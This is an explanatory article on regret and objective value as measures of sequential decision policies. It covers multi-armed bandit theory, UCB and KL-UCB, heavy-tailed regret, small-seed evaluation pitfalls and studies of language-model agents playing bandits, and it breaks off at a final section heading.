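# Regret and objective value as measures of sequential decision policies

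## What regret and objective value measure

In a sequential decision problem, a person or program chooses repeatedly, and each choice affects what happens later or what the chooser knows later. Examples include a doctor assigning treatments to one patient after another, or a program steering a robot arm or picking the next advertisement for a website. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists score rules for making these choices in two main ways. They can report what a rule obtained, such as its reward, cost or success rate, or they can report its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best achievable result.

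Regret and objective value come from the same experiments and often rank policies in the same order. When the rankings differ, the cause is usually the choice of averaging method or benchmark, and simple arithmetic is enough to find it.

### Policies, instances and value

A policy is a rule that picks an action from the observations made so far. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a sequence of decision rules that work on a growing history of perceptions and earlier decisions. They note that a standard planning algorithm can compute an optimal policy if the workings of the environment are given in advance; otherwise, some learning is needed. Whether a policy was planned or learned hardly matters for scoring, since a route planner and a trained neural network both turn observations into actions and so both count as policies.

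An instance is one concrete problem from a test set, such as one maze, one road network or one row of slot machines with particular odds. The objective value of a policy π on an instance, written J(π), is the expected total reward (or cost) the policy obtains there, in the task's own units. "Expected" means averaged over any randomness in the problem and the policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, this quantity is called the expected return.

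An optimal policy, π\*, is one that no other policy beats on J. The regret of π is then

J(π\*) − J(π).

When the objective is a cost, regret is the policy's cost minus the optimal cost, so a delivery route of 50 minutes has a regret of 8 minutes if the best route takes 42. Signs are a common source of confusion. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses costs in its proofs but plots some results as rewards, where zero is optimal and more negative values are worse, and states the convention in each caption.

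Regret measures how far a policy falls short of a comparator, which can be the optimal policy or another policy or score. A traditional choice is the best single action in hindsight. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) instead uses an optimal policy, which is a stricter test. *Near-optimal Active Reconstruction* (2025) uses a weaker comparator, a solution that is only near-optimal, so a policy can beat it and have negative regret. The strongest comparators have information that the policy lacks, which can include knowledge of the future. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) subtracts a policy's value from that of an agent who already knows the hidden state of the system. Even the best possible learner will usually have some regret against such a comparator, so positive regret does not prove that any policy could have done better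 with the information available.

### Regret while learning and regret at the end

Much of the theory of regret concerns the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. In each round a player picks one of several arms and sees the payoff of that arm only. Write μ\* for the average payoff of the best arm and μ(t) for the average payoff of the arm chosen in round t. Cumulative regret after n rounds is the sum of the gaps:

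[μ\* − μ(1)] + [μ\* − μ(2)] + … + [μ\* − μ(n)].

Theorists call this version pseudo-regret because it uses the arms' true averages and leaves out the random variation in individual payoffs. Simple regret measures only the gap of the arm the player finally recommends.

Suppose two treatments cure 60% and 50% of patients, and a trial of 100 patients alternates between them. Each of the 50 patients given the worse treatment loses 0.1 expected cures, so the cumulative regret is 5 cures. If the trial ends by recommending the better treatment, its simple regret is zero.

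Which of these matters depends on who is affected by mistakes made while learning. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a trial for a severe disease with the testing of a face cream. In the disease trial, the test subjects are also the patients, so every wrong assignment counts. The cream's makers test several formulas before selling any, and they care only about the one they end up selling.

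Bubeck and colleagues proved that a policy can't do well on both cumulative and simple regret in the long run. To keep cumulative regret low, a policy must seldom pull the arms that look bad, and the best algorithms pull each of them a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, n. That leaves little data to correct an unlucky early impression of the best arm. With three or more arms, such a policy has an expected simple regret that shrinks no faster than some power of n on unfavourable problems, whereas sampling the arms evenly makes it shrink exponentially. For small and moderate n, however, Bubeck and colleagues found, in theory and in simulations, that strategies built for low cumulative regret can make better final recommendations than even sampling.

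The distinction applies to whole policies as well as single actions. Training produces a series of policies, and *Reasoning without Regret* (2025) defines regret as the sum of J(π\*) − J(π) over all of them. Measuring this gap for the final policy alone gives a form of simple regret.

### Where the idea came from

Regret entered statistics as a correction to an older criterion. Abraham Wald, who developed statistical decision theory in the 1940s, had proposed judging a decision rule by its worst case when the probabilities of the states of the world are unknown. Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that this was "ultrapessimistic" and could lead a decision maker to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. The alternative associated with Savage, minimax regret, selects the rule whose largest regret across the states considered possible is smallest. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019)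 interprets maximum regret as a distance from optimality, so a rule with small maximum regret is close to the best choice whichever state is true.

When there are two options, regret in a given state is the probability of picking the worse one multiplied by how much worse it is. Manski and Tetenov compared two ways of choosing a treatment after a trial with 145 patients in each group. Picking the treatment with the better average outcome gave a maximum regret of 0.01 in success probability, compared with 0.05 for picking by a conventional significance test at the 5% level. The significance test guards against one kind of error and does not account for how large a loss each error causes.

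Herbert Robbins introduced the sequential version in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. A simple policy is to stay with a coin after heads and switch after tails. Robbins compared its long-run income with that of someone who always tosses the better coin, and found that it loses at most 17.2 cents a toss "due to ignorance" of which coin is better. A policy that picks a coin at random and sticks with it can lose 50 cents a toss. This loss is the same quantity as regret, though Robbins never used the word. He also posed the minimax problem for it and proved that some policies drive the loss per toss to zero. These policies sample each coin on a fixed schedule that grows sparser over time, and otherwise toss the coin with the better average so far.

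Researchers next studied how fast the loss can vanish. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the modern analysis to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins, which introduced upper confidence bounds. A policy using this technique adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated payoff, then pulls the arm with the highest total. Such policies keep pseudo-regret to a multiple of the logarithm of n.

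*The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization* (2026) uses Savage's criterion to measure how much a seller gains by testing a set of products on customers before deciding what to stock. The gain is how much the test lowers the minimax regret of the final decision, rather than how accurately it measures customers' tastes.

### Runs, seeds and intervals

All these definitions use expected values, but experimenters observe only individual runs. A run is one complete execution of training or evaluation under one random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The same seed should reproduce the same run, and changing the seed often changes the score noticeably.

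If five runs of a policy score 40, 44, 45, 47 and 54, their average is 46. The standard error measures how much that average would typically vary if someone repeated the five-run experiment with new seeds. Its estimate is the standard deviation of the scores (about 5.1) divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 2.3. Halving the standard error would take four times as many runs.

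The procedure for computing a 95% confidence interval gives a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. With five runs and roughly bell-shaped scores, the interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side of the average, which here gives 39.6 to 52.4. Five runs are too few to check whether the scores are bell-shaped. If the comparator is a known number, the interval for regret has the same width.

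### Why mean regret and mean value agree

Take a fixed set of N instances. Write J(π, i) for the value that policy π obtains on instance i and c(i) for the comparator's value there. The regret on that instance is c(i) − J(π, i), and averaging over the set gives

mean regret of π = (1/N) Σ [c(i) − J(π, i)]
= (1/N) Σ c(i) − (1/N) Σ J(π, i)
= C − mean value of π.

C is the average of the comparator's values. It doesn't contain π, so it is the same for every policy. A policy with a higher mean value therefore has a lower mean regret, by the same margin. The proof doesn't require the comparator to be optimal. The values c(i) could be a human player's scores or arbitrary numbers, and the ranking would be the same.

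The same cancellation occurs in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which models how people choose between two short stretches of behaviour. If both stretches start in the same state, that state's optimal value cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. Similarly, the best arm's expected total reward over n rounds is constant for a given bandit, so minimising expected cumulative regret is equivalent to maximising expected total reward.

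Readers can use this to check published results. If a ranking by mean regret disagrees with a ranking by mean value, something besides the measure has changed. The policies may have faced different instances or comparators, or the results may have been averaged differently.

### Where the rankings part

Two instances show how much the averaging matters. The best achievable value is 10 on the small instance and 100 on the large one. Policy A obtains 10 on the small instance and 80 on the large one, while Policy B obtains 5 and 90.

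| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the small instance (optimum 10) | 10 | 5 | A |
| Value on the large instance (optimum 100) | 80 | 90 | B |
| Mean value | 45 | 47.5 | B |
| Mean regret | 10 | 7.5 | B |
| Worst-case value | 10 | 5 | A |
| Worst-case regret | 20 | 10 | B |
| Mean of the per-instance percentage gaps | 10% | 30% | A |
| Total regret divided by total optimal value | 18.2% | 13.6% | B |

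Mean value and mean regret rank the two policies the same way because they add up to 55, the average optimum, for each policy. Worst-case value and worst-case regret rank them differently because the worst cases fall on different instances. Both policies have their lowest value on the small instance, where the optimum is 10, so worst-case value compares them only on that instance. Both have their largest regret on the large instance, where there is more to lose. Averages preserve subtraction but maximums generally do not, so worst-case value and worst-case regret need not add up to the same total for every policy.

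The percentage gaps favour A for another reason. Each gap is the regret divided by that instance's own optimum, so a point lost on the small instance counts as much as ten points lost on the large one. B's shortfall of 5 becomes 50%, while A's shortfall of 20 becomes only 20%. The same weighting also puts A first when one reports value instead of regret, since the mean fraction of the optimum achieved is 90% for A and 70% for B. Dividing total regret by total optimal value, which is 110 for both policies, gives every point the same weight and so rescales mean regret without changing the ranking.

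The right weighting depends on what a point is worth. If the points are dollars, a dollar lost on the large instance matters as much as a dollar lost on the small one, so there is a strong case for the plain mean. If they are scores from unrelated games, the plain mean mostly reflects whichever game awards the most points, and some normalised regret (regret divided by a reference quantity) makes more sense. Ratios are also useful when every algorithm's regret must grow in proportion to the time horizon. For such problems, *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* uses the fraction of the optimal reward that an algorithm can guarantee. Ratios become unreliable when the optimum is close to zero, so Ouerdane and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to keep the division from failing.

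Normalising can also reveal differences that raw scores hide. Ouerdane and colleagues used 160 generated control problems, each with a known optimal cost, to compare two training pipelines that differed only in the optimiser (the routine that adjusts the network's weights). Each pipeline was tested on 80 problems. With cost expressed as a multiple of the optimum, the variance across problems differed between the pipelines by a factor of about 2.6. This suggests a difference in consistency, not that either optimiser is better. The F-test used to compare the variances also assumes normally distributed data, which is doubtful for ratios that can't fall much below one.

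Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that, under worst-case regret, adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options wins. If nobody knew the optima for the instances in the table, the comparator could be the best score any candidate achieved. With only A and B, the comparator is 10 on the small instance and 90 on the other, so worst-case regret is 10 for A and 5 for B, and B wins. Adding a policy C that scores 20 and 0 raises the comparator on the small instance to 20. B's worst-case regret becomes 15 and A's stays at 10, so A wins, and C comes last with 90. Adding C doesn't change the order of A and B under mean regret, because it raises the mean regret of each by 5 points.

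Chernoff thought the defect very serious. Manski does not, because when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This is a fair defence for someone choosing a single action, but it is less reassuring for a published ranking, where a weak entry could decide which of two strong ones comes first.

### What each number leaves out

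A reader can't tell from a mean value of 45 whether 55 or 500 was possible. Ouerdane and colleagues make the same criticism of reinforcement learning benchmarks in general. When nobody knows the optimum, a higher return shows that one algorithm beat another, but not whether all of them were poor. They therefore choose an optimal policy and its value first, construct an environment in which that policy is provably optimal, and hide both from the algorithms during training. On one such task, a simulated vehicle with delayed controls, the algorithm PPO came close to the optimum while four other well-known algorithms stayed far from it. Returns alone would have ranked PPO first but wouldn't have shown that it had almost no room to improve.

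Regret, in turn, doesn't measure how much reward a policy earns. If both of Robbins's coins land heads one time in ten, every policy has zero regret and earns ten cents a toss. In the table, A has zero regret on the small instance and earns 10, while B has a regret of 10 on the large instance and earns 90. Regret and reward can also rise together. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* plots both for a problem with two hidden states and varies the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. A higher factor lengthens the effective horizon, so the agent collects more reward but also accumulates more regret, which would look like a decline in performance if regret were the only measure reported.

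## Simulated two-armed bandits and rare bad runs

In a simulation, the experimenter sets each arm's true average reward, and so knows the comparator exactly and can separate a policy's mistakes from its luck. The simplest case is the two-armed Bernoulli bandit, in which every pull gives a reward of 1 or 0 and each arm has a fixed probability of giving 1. Most of the examples below use arms with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, a pair that Garivier and Cappé (2011) simulated in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*.

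### How an upper-confidence-bound algorithm chooses

A basic upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm pulls each arm once. In every later round t it takes three steps:

1. For each arm, divide the total payoff so far by the number of pulls, N, to estimate the arm's average.
2. Add a bonus of √(log t / 2N) to each estimate.
3. Pull the arm with the highest sum and record the payoff.

The bonus shrinks each time the algorithm pulls the arm and grows slowly while the arm is unused. Suppose that after 100 rounds the good arm has given a reward in 72 of 80 pulls and the worse arm in 16 of 20. The average reward plus the bonus is 1.07 for the good arm and 1.14 for the worse one, so the algorithm pulls the worse arm next, because its fewer pulls give it a larger bonus.

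No probability can be as high as 1.14, and KL-UCB fixes this defect. Its upper bound for an arm with observed success rate p is the largest probability q that satisfies

The condition is N × d(p, q) ≤ log t, where d(p, q) = p [log p − log q] + (1 − p) [log(1 − p) − log(1 − q)].

The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly evidence builds up against q when the true probability is p. In the example the bounds become 0.972 and 0.971, so KL-UCB selects the good arm by a narrow margin. Garivier and Cappé use a slightly larger threshold than log t in their proofs but recommend log t in practice.

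Over a long horizon of n rounds, the theoretical upper bound on expected pulls of the worse arm is about 50 log n for basic UCB and about 22.5 log n for KL-UCB. The KL-UCB bound matches the minimum that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 for algorithms that do reasonably well on every Bernoulli bandit.

### Removing the noise in the payoffs

The pseudo-regret of a single run is each arm's gap multiplied by its number of pulls, summed over the arms. Here the worse arm's gap is 0.1, so a run with 300 pulls of that arm has a pseudo-regret of 30. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use the name only for the average of this quantity over runs. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) applies the name to individual runs, which is more useful for studying how runs differ.

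Pseudo-regret leaves out random variation in payoffs. Suppose both arms are fair coins that pay 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Every policy is equally good, so pseudo-regret is zero in every run. But the total payoff over 1,000 tosses averages 500 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25), or about 16, so one run may earn 480 and another 520.

The noise in regret disappears only when the experimenter replaces each payoff with the true average of the chosen arm. If regret is computed as 500 minus the payoff actually received, it still has a standard deviation of 16, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the spread. Using true averages also removes the noise from objective value, because the chosen arms' true averages sum to exactly 500 in every run.

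Measuring regret against actual payoffs can even produce regret when a policy made no mistake. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi define plain regret against whichever arm turned out to pay most over the run. If two fair coins are each tossed 1,000 times, the luckier one lands heads about 509 times on average, while any policy for choosing between them averages 500, so every policy has an expected regret of about 9. This gap grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which is why they study pseudo-regret, for which logarithmic growth is achievable.

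Noise also matters in the 0.9 and 0.8 bandit. A policy that always pulls the good arm for 5,000 rounds earns 4,500 on average, with a standard deviation of 21 between runs. That standard deviation is about as large as KL-UCB's expected regret over the same number of rounds, which is about 19 according to its long-run formula.

### How a good arm gets abandoned

Even without payoff noise, runs of the same algorithm can differ widely. Garivier and Cappé compared KL-UCB with five other algorithms, counting how often each pulled the worse arm in 5,000 rounds, over 50,000 independent runs. KL-UCB pulled it least often on average. UCB-Tuned, which adjusts its bonus to the estimated variance of the payoffs, came close on average but had a few very bad runs.

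They explain that in most runs the estimates rank the arms correctly almost throughout, and regret stays of order log n. Occasionally, the best arm gives low rewards at the start while a worse arm gives high ones. The algorithm then rarely plays the best arm, so it gathers little new data on it and may repeat the mistake for most of the run.

The KL-UCB formula shows how long this can last. If the good arm gives a reward of 0 on each of its first k pulls, its upper bound in round t is 1 − t^(−1/k). The worse arm's bound settles a little above 0.8, so the algorithm doesn't return to the good arm until roughly round 5^k or later. Four zeros in a row (a one in 10,000 chance) typically delay the return past round 625, five (one in 100,000) past round 3,125, and six (one in a million) past round 15,625. Each additional zero multiplies the delay by roughly 5 and divides the chance by 10, so the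 chance of a delay longer than x rounds falls roughly as x^(−1.43), where 1.43 is log 10 / log 5.

This is a slow decline compared with the bell curve, whose tails shrink faster than exponentially. In *Tuning bandit algorithms in stochastic environments*, Audibert, Munos and Szepesvari (2007) had already found, "rather unexpectedly", that the regret of standard UCB algorithms concentrates only at a polynomial rate, except on some very special bandits.

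### The truncated-Cauchy tail

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that the problem comes with optimising for expected regret. They call an algorithm optimised if its expected number of pulls of each worse arm matches the Lai–Robbins minimum as the horizon T grows. For many reward distributions, including bell-shaped rewards with a known variance, every optimised algorithm satisfies

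P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between any fixed power of T below 1 and a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio approaching 1, so the formula ignores constant factors. The Cauchy distribution has a tail of this shape. The regret version is truncated because a run of T rounds can lose only so much.

By Markov's inequality, the chance that regret exceeds x is at most the expected regret divided by x, so an algorithm with logarithmic expected regret can't have a tail much heavier than 1/x. Optimised algorithms essentially reach that limit. If the tail were exactly proportional to 1/x, runs with regret between 100 and 1,000 would contribute as much to the mean as runs with regret between 10 and 100, despite being ten times rarer.

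The proof uses a change of measure, which means calculating a probability in one world by way of another. For two arms it goes as follows:

1. Let the arms have averages μ₁ and μ₂, with arm 1 better. Imagine a second world in which arm 1 has a lower average m, below μ₂, and arm 2 is unchanged.
2. In the imagined world arm 2 is best, so an optimised algorithm pulls arm 1 only about log T / d(m, μ₂) times and spends nearly all its rounds on arm 2.
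3. In the real world, arm 1 can produce the same payoffs by bad luck. Each pull makes the coincidence less likely by a factor of about e^(−d(m, μ₁)).
4. Over all the pulls of arm 1, the probability is therefore about T raised to the power −d(m, μ₁)/d(m, μ₂).

The algorithm chooses arms using only the payoffs, so it acts the same way in both worlds when they produce the same data. In the real world, it then pulls the worse arm almost every time. Fan and Glynn choose m to make the probability as large as possible. For normally distributed rewards with means of 0.1 and 0, the exponent is −1.21 at m = −1 and −1.02 at m = −10, and it approaches −1 as m falls further.

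Large regret is much less likely to come from overrating the bad arm than from underrating the good one. The algorithm keeps pulling an arm it overrates, so the bad arm would need a number of lucky payoffs proportional to T to stay overrated, whereas underrating the good arm takes a number of unlucky payoffs proportional only to log T.

The exact 1/x result requires a condition that Fan and Glynn call discrimination equivalence, which Bernoulli arms don't meet. A Bernoulli arm can't do worse than return zero every time, and a streak of zeros is always stronger evidence against a probability of 0.9 than against 0.8. For KL-UCB on this pair, their formula gives an exponent of −log 0.1 / log 0.2, or −1.43, which matches the count of zeros above. The tail is lighter than Cauchy but still polynomial, and it gets nearer to Cauchy as the arms' probabilities get closer. For probabilities of 0.9 and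 0.89, the exponent is −1.04. Fan and Glynn also simulated KL-UCB for 5,000 rounds on arms with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the results agreed with the predicted exponent of −1.36.

In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extended the analysis to broader families of rewards. They found the exact exponent of the regret tail for a generalised KL-UCB when rewards can take only a known, finite set of values. For arbitrary rewards between two limits, they proved that the tail is no heavier than about 1/x, but a gap remains between this upper bound and the best lower bound.

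All these exponents depend on the algorithm's model of the rewards being right. Fan and Glynn calculated what happens to KL-UCB when Bernoulli rewards come in streaks. If the two arms have long-run averages of 0.8 and 0.7 and their rewards are independent, the exponent is −1.34. If the better arm instead succeeds with probability 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, its average is still 0.8 but the exponent becomes −0.58. With a tail that heavy, expected regret grows as a power of T instead of logarithmically.

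### More exploration for a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to multiply KL-UCB's threshold by 1 + b for some positive b, which makes the algorithm try neglected arms sooner. The tail exponent becomes −(1 + b) or lower, and long-run expected regret rises by a factor of 1 + b. If the good arm in the 0.9 and 0.8 bandit starts with five zeros and the worse arm yields rewards at its average rate, doubling the threshold makes the algorithm return to the good arm around round 285 instead of 5,500. By the long-run formula, doubling also raises expected regret at 5,000 rounds from about 19 to about 38.

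They also proved that any algorithm that guarantees a tail exponent of −(1 + b) on every bandit in a family must have at least 1 + b times the minimum expected regret in the long run. Whether reducing the risk of a very bad run justifies the higher expected regret depends on how much harm such a run would do. A hospital running a single trial has more reason to accept the higher expected regret than an advertiser who can average losses over thousands of small campaigns.

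A larger threshold still leaves a polynomial tail. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) sets a stricter standard, under which a policy is light-tailed only if the probability of regret proportional to T falls exponentially in some power of T. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) derives how light the tail can be for a given growth rate of expected regret. On a fixed bandit, the lightest achievable tail also depends on whether the policy knows the horizon in advance.

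### Missing the bad runs with five or ten seeds

A small experiment can easily miss rare failures. If 2% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.98^5, or 0.90, with five independent seeds and 0.98^10, or 0.82, with ten. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 149 seeds. The 2% rate is only an illustration, since KL-UCB fails much less often than this on the 0.9 and 0.8 bandit. Experiments with five or ten seeds are common in deep reinforcement learning, where each run takes a lot of compute.

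Suppose 2% of runs fail with a regret of about 400, and the rest have an average regret of 15 with a standard deviation of 5. The true mean is then 0.98 × 15 + 0.02 × 400 = 22.7. An experiment with five seeds and no failures will give an estimate near 15, about a third too low. One failure among the five seeds raises the estimate to about 92, four times the true mean. The estimates are right on average, but about nine in ten are too low.

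The confidence interval gives little warning, because it takes its width from the spread of the observed runs:

| Seeds | Chance of seeing no failure | Typical 95% interval if none appears | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 8.8 to 21.2 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 11.4 to 18.6 | 22.7 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 13.6 to 16.4 | 22.7 |

Including failures raises the true standard deviation from 5 to about 54, so the correct standard error for five seeds is 24, not 2.2. Until a seed fails, adding more seeds narrows the interval around the wrong value. With ten seeds, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean in only about 19% of experiments.

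Because regret has heavy tails, the spread among typical runs becomes a poorer guide to the true variance as the horizon T grows. For bell-shaped rewards, Fan and Glynn report that the standard deviation of regret in typical runs grows only as the square root of log T. Rare runs make the mean squared regret grow almost as fast as T, or faster.

Small samples can also reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a safer policy never fails and has an average regret of 18, with the same standard deviation of 5. It is better than the risky policy, whose true mean is 22.7, but about three in four experiments with five or ten seeds per policy will rank the risky one first. In Garivier and Cappé's two-armed simulation, results from 1,000 runs or fewer were unreliable and typically made risky algorithms, UCB-Tuned in particular, look better than they were. They warn more generally against using far fewer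 runs than there are rounds in each run.

Measuring reward instead of regret doesn't make failures easier to catch, since they occur in the same seeds either way, but it does change the interval. Over 5,000 rounds the risky policy's true mean reward is 4,500 − 22.7, or 4,477.3. Payoff noise raises the standard deviation of ordinary runs to about 22, so five seeds without a failure typically give an interval of 4,458 to 4,512, which contains the true mean only because the noise makes it so wide. The pseudo-regret interval from the same five runs is much narrower and typically excludes the true value.

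## Language-model agents choosing among unknown options

A language model can also choose arms in a bandit problem. In each round, a program sends a prompt describing the arms and the payoffs so far, the model replies with the name of an arm, and the program adds the new payoff to the next prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever it learns about the arms comes from the prompt. Experimenters can compute its regret as they do for UCB.

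Language-model agents take much more computation to run than algorithms like UCB. A UCB run of 100 rounds takes a fraction of a second on a laptop, while a language model has to answer 100 separate queries. Studies of language models therefore often use only 5 to 60 runs, whereas Garivier and Cappé ran each algorithm 50,000 times.

### What ten runs can show about reward

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment that several later studies build on. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all released by 2023, so their results are mainly of historical interest. In their main bandit, the best of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other four did so with probability 0.4, and each run lasted 100 rounds. They varied the prompt, for example by hinting at the need to explore, replacing the raw history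 with an average for each arm, or asking the model to reason in writing before answering. They ran each combination 10 or 20 times.

The baselines were three standard algorithms, each run 1,000 times: UCB, Thompson sampling and Greedy. Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each arm from that arm's current probability distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. Greedy tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the best average so far.

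Ten runs are too few to measure reward precisely in this bandit. Always playing the best arm earns 60 points on average and never playing it earns 40, so every policy's expected total lies between those values. Each payoff has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the total for one run has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.24), or 4.9. The mean of ten runs then has a standard error of 1.55, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of √2 × 1.55, or 2.2. A 95% interval for the difference extends about 4.6 points each way. The median totals for UCB and Greedy were 3 points apart, at 51 and 48.

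Even a standard error of 2.2 is optimistic, because it assumes that a method chooses equally well in every run. If a method settles on the best arm in half its runs and on a worse arm in the other half, its expected total is 60 in some runs and 40 in others. This variation between runs adds a standard deviation of 10, which raises the standard error of a difference between two such methods to 5.0. Scoring by pseudo-regret, which leaves out random variation in the payoffs, would only reduce it to 4.5.

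Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were too small to tell successful methods from unsuccessful ones by reward alone. More runs were impractical because giving a single prompt design the same 1,000 runs as the baselines would have taken 100,000 queries.

### Suffix failures

They instead looked for suffix failures, a symptom that a small experiment could detect. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the policy never picks the best arm from round t to the end. The suffix failure frequency is the share of runs that have one, usually with t set to the halfway point.

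At 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had suffix failures in 5 of 10 runs, against 2% of runs for UCB. If GPT-4's true rate were also 2%, the chance of five or more failures in ten runs would be less than one in a million. The 95% interval for GPT-4's true rate is wide, from 19% to 81%, but all of it is well above UCB's rate. Suffix failures are easier to detect than a difference in reward because the rates are far apart and the count depends only on which arms the model chose. In a longer experiment, with 20 runs of 500 rounds each, GPT-4 with the same prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs, and this time its average reward was clearly lower too.

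After 100 rounds, however, the basic prompt had the higher median total reward, at 52.6 points against 49.4 for the only prompt design that Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged successful. That design combined a hint to explore, a summarised history and written reasoning, and it had no suffix failures. A run that happens to settle on the best arm early loses almost no reward to exploration, and over a short horizon enough such runs can keep the median high even when others settle on a worse arm. With each further round, a run stuck on a worse arm loses another 0.2 points, whereas a good explorer loses less and less to exploration.

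Greedy easily gets stuck on a worse arm. If the best arm gives a reward of 0 on its first pull and at least one other arm gives 1, Greedy never chooses the best arm again, because the best arm's average stays at 0 while the other arm's stays above 0. The chance of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or 35%, which accounts for most of Greedy's 48% failure rate.

However, a bad policy can also have a low suffix failure frequency. Picking arms at random almost never produces a suffix failure, since the chance of missing the best arm for 50 rounds is about 1 in 70,000, yet it loses 16 of the 20 points a policy could lose. Two GPT-4 prompt designs behaved similarly, continuing to play all five arms about equally often. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also tracked how often each policy played its least-used arm.

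Small samples also make suffix failure rates imprecise. In a follow-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds per prompt, the successful prompt had a failure rate of 3%, or 1 run, and the same prompt with a raw history had a rate of 12%, or 5 runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe the two as behaving in fundamentally different ways, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time if the prompts were equally reliable. The failure counts alone therefore don't establish a difference, though plots of individual runs also suggest one.

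### Training a model to imitate UCB

Training might make a model explore well when prompting doesn't. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits. In their main setting, they drew each arm's true average payoff from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and individual payoffs varied around that average with the same standard deviation. At each training step, the model played 50 rounds on each of 64 new bandits, and the PPO algorithm then adjusted the model's weights.

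The study compared three training signals: the raw payoff, a score based on the true regret of the chosen arm, and a score of 1 whenever the model chose the same arm as the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. Another model learned by imitating about 32,000 worked examples of UCB's arithmetic.

Every policy then played the same 64 bandits for 300 rounds. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model and the baselines, with exact binomial intervals calculated from the counts:

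| Policy | Average reward per round | Suffix failures at step 150 | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 0 of 64 | 0% to 5.6% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 0 of 64 | 0% to 5.6% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 16 of 64 | 15.0% to 37.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 3 of 64 | 1.0% to 13.1% |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 6 of 64 | 3.5% to 19.3% |

Training to match UCB raised the average reward from 0.79 to 1.05, while the suffix failure rate rose from 0 to 9.4%. The intervals for the two failure rates overlap, which doesn't settle whether the rates differ. Both models played the same bandits, and the trained model failed on six of them while the untrained model failed on none. If training made no difference, each of the six failures would have been equally likely to come from either model, and the chance of all six coming from the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁶,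 or 3.1%. That is moderate evidence that training increased failures, but it is weaker if one allows for the four trained versions that Chen and colleagues compared with the original.

The data don't show that the trained model and UCB fail at different rates. Even if the model failed on all three bandits where UCB did, plus three others, the probability of a split this uneven by chance is 25%. The data also don't show that UCB fails more often than the untrained model, since that comparison is also three failures against none. The trained model's lead of 0.01 in average reward could also be chance, because randomness in the payoffs alone gives that difference a standard error of about 0.01.

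Average reward also fails to distinguish Greedy from Thompson sampling, though Greedy abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs and Thompson sampling never did. This is partly because some suffix failures lose more reward than others. In the bandit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, every wrong arm was 0.2 worse than the best one. Here the gaps are random, so a policy that settles for an arm almost as good as the best one counts as a failure but loses very little reward.

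The untrained model's clean record doesn't reflect skill either. It chose the arm with the highest average so far in only 65% of rounds, so it kept returning to arms there was good reason to drop.

The trained model's written reasoning helps to explain its failures. In 98% of its explanations, it replaced t in UCB's bonus with one plus the arm's number of pulls, so an arm's bonus does not grow while the arm goes unpulled. Suppose the best arm has a true average of 1.2 but gives a reward of 0.2 on its first pull. With the weight of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used for UCB, the arm's score stays at 0.62, and the model keeps choosing another arm that averages 0.8. UCB would typically return to the best arm within a few dozen rounds.

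Chen and colleagues conclude that training makes models more prone to early catastrophic failure, but the results for their smaller model are mixed. Before training, it had suffix failures on 8 of 64 bandits. Training it to match UCB raised the count to 11, while training it on the regret-based score reduced it to 1. The evidence for that reduction is about as strong as the evidence for the increase in the larger model.

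All 64 episodes test the same trained model, so the intervals describe how its results vary from one bandit to another. A second training run might have produced a more cautious agent. Chen and colleagues also kept the saved version of each model with the lowest cumulative regret, and this rule could favour greedy versions.

### Run counts in the 2026 studies

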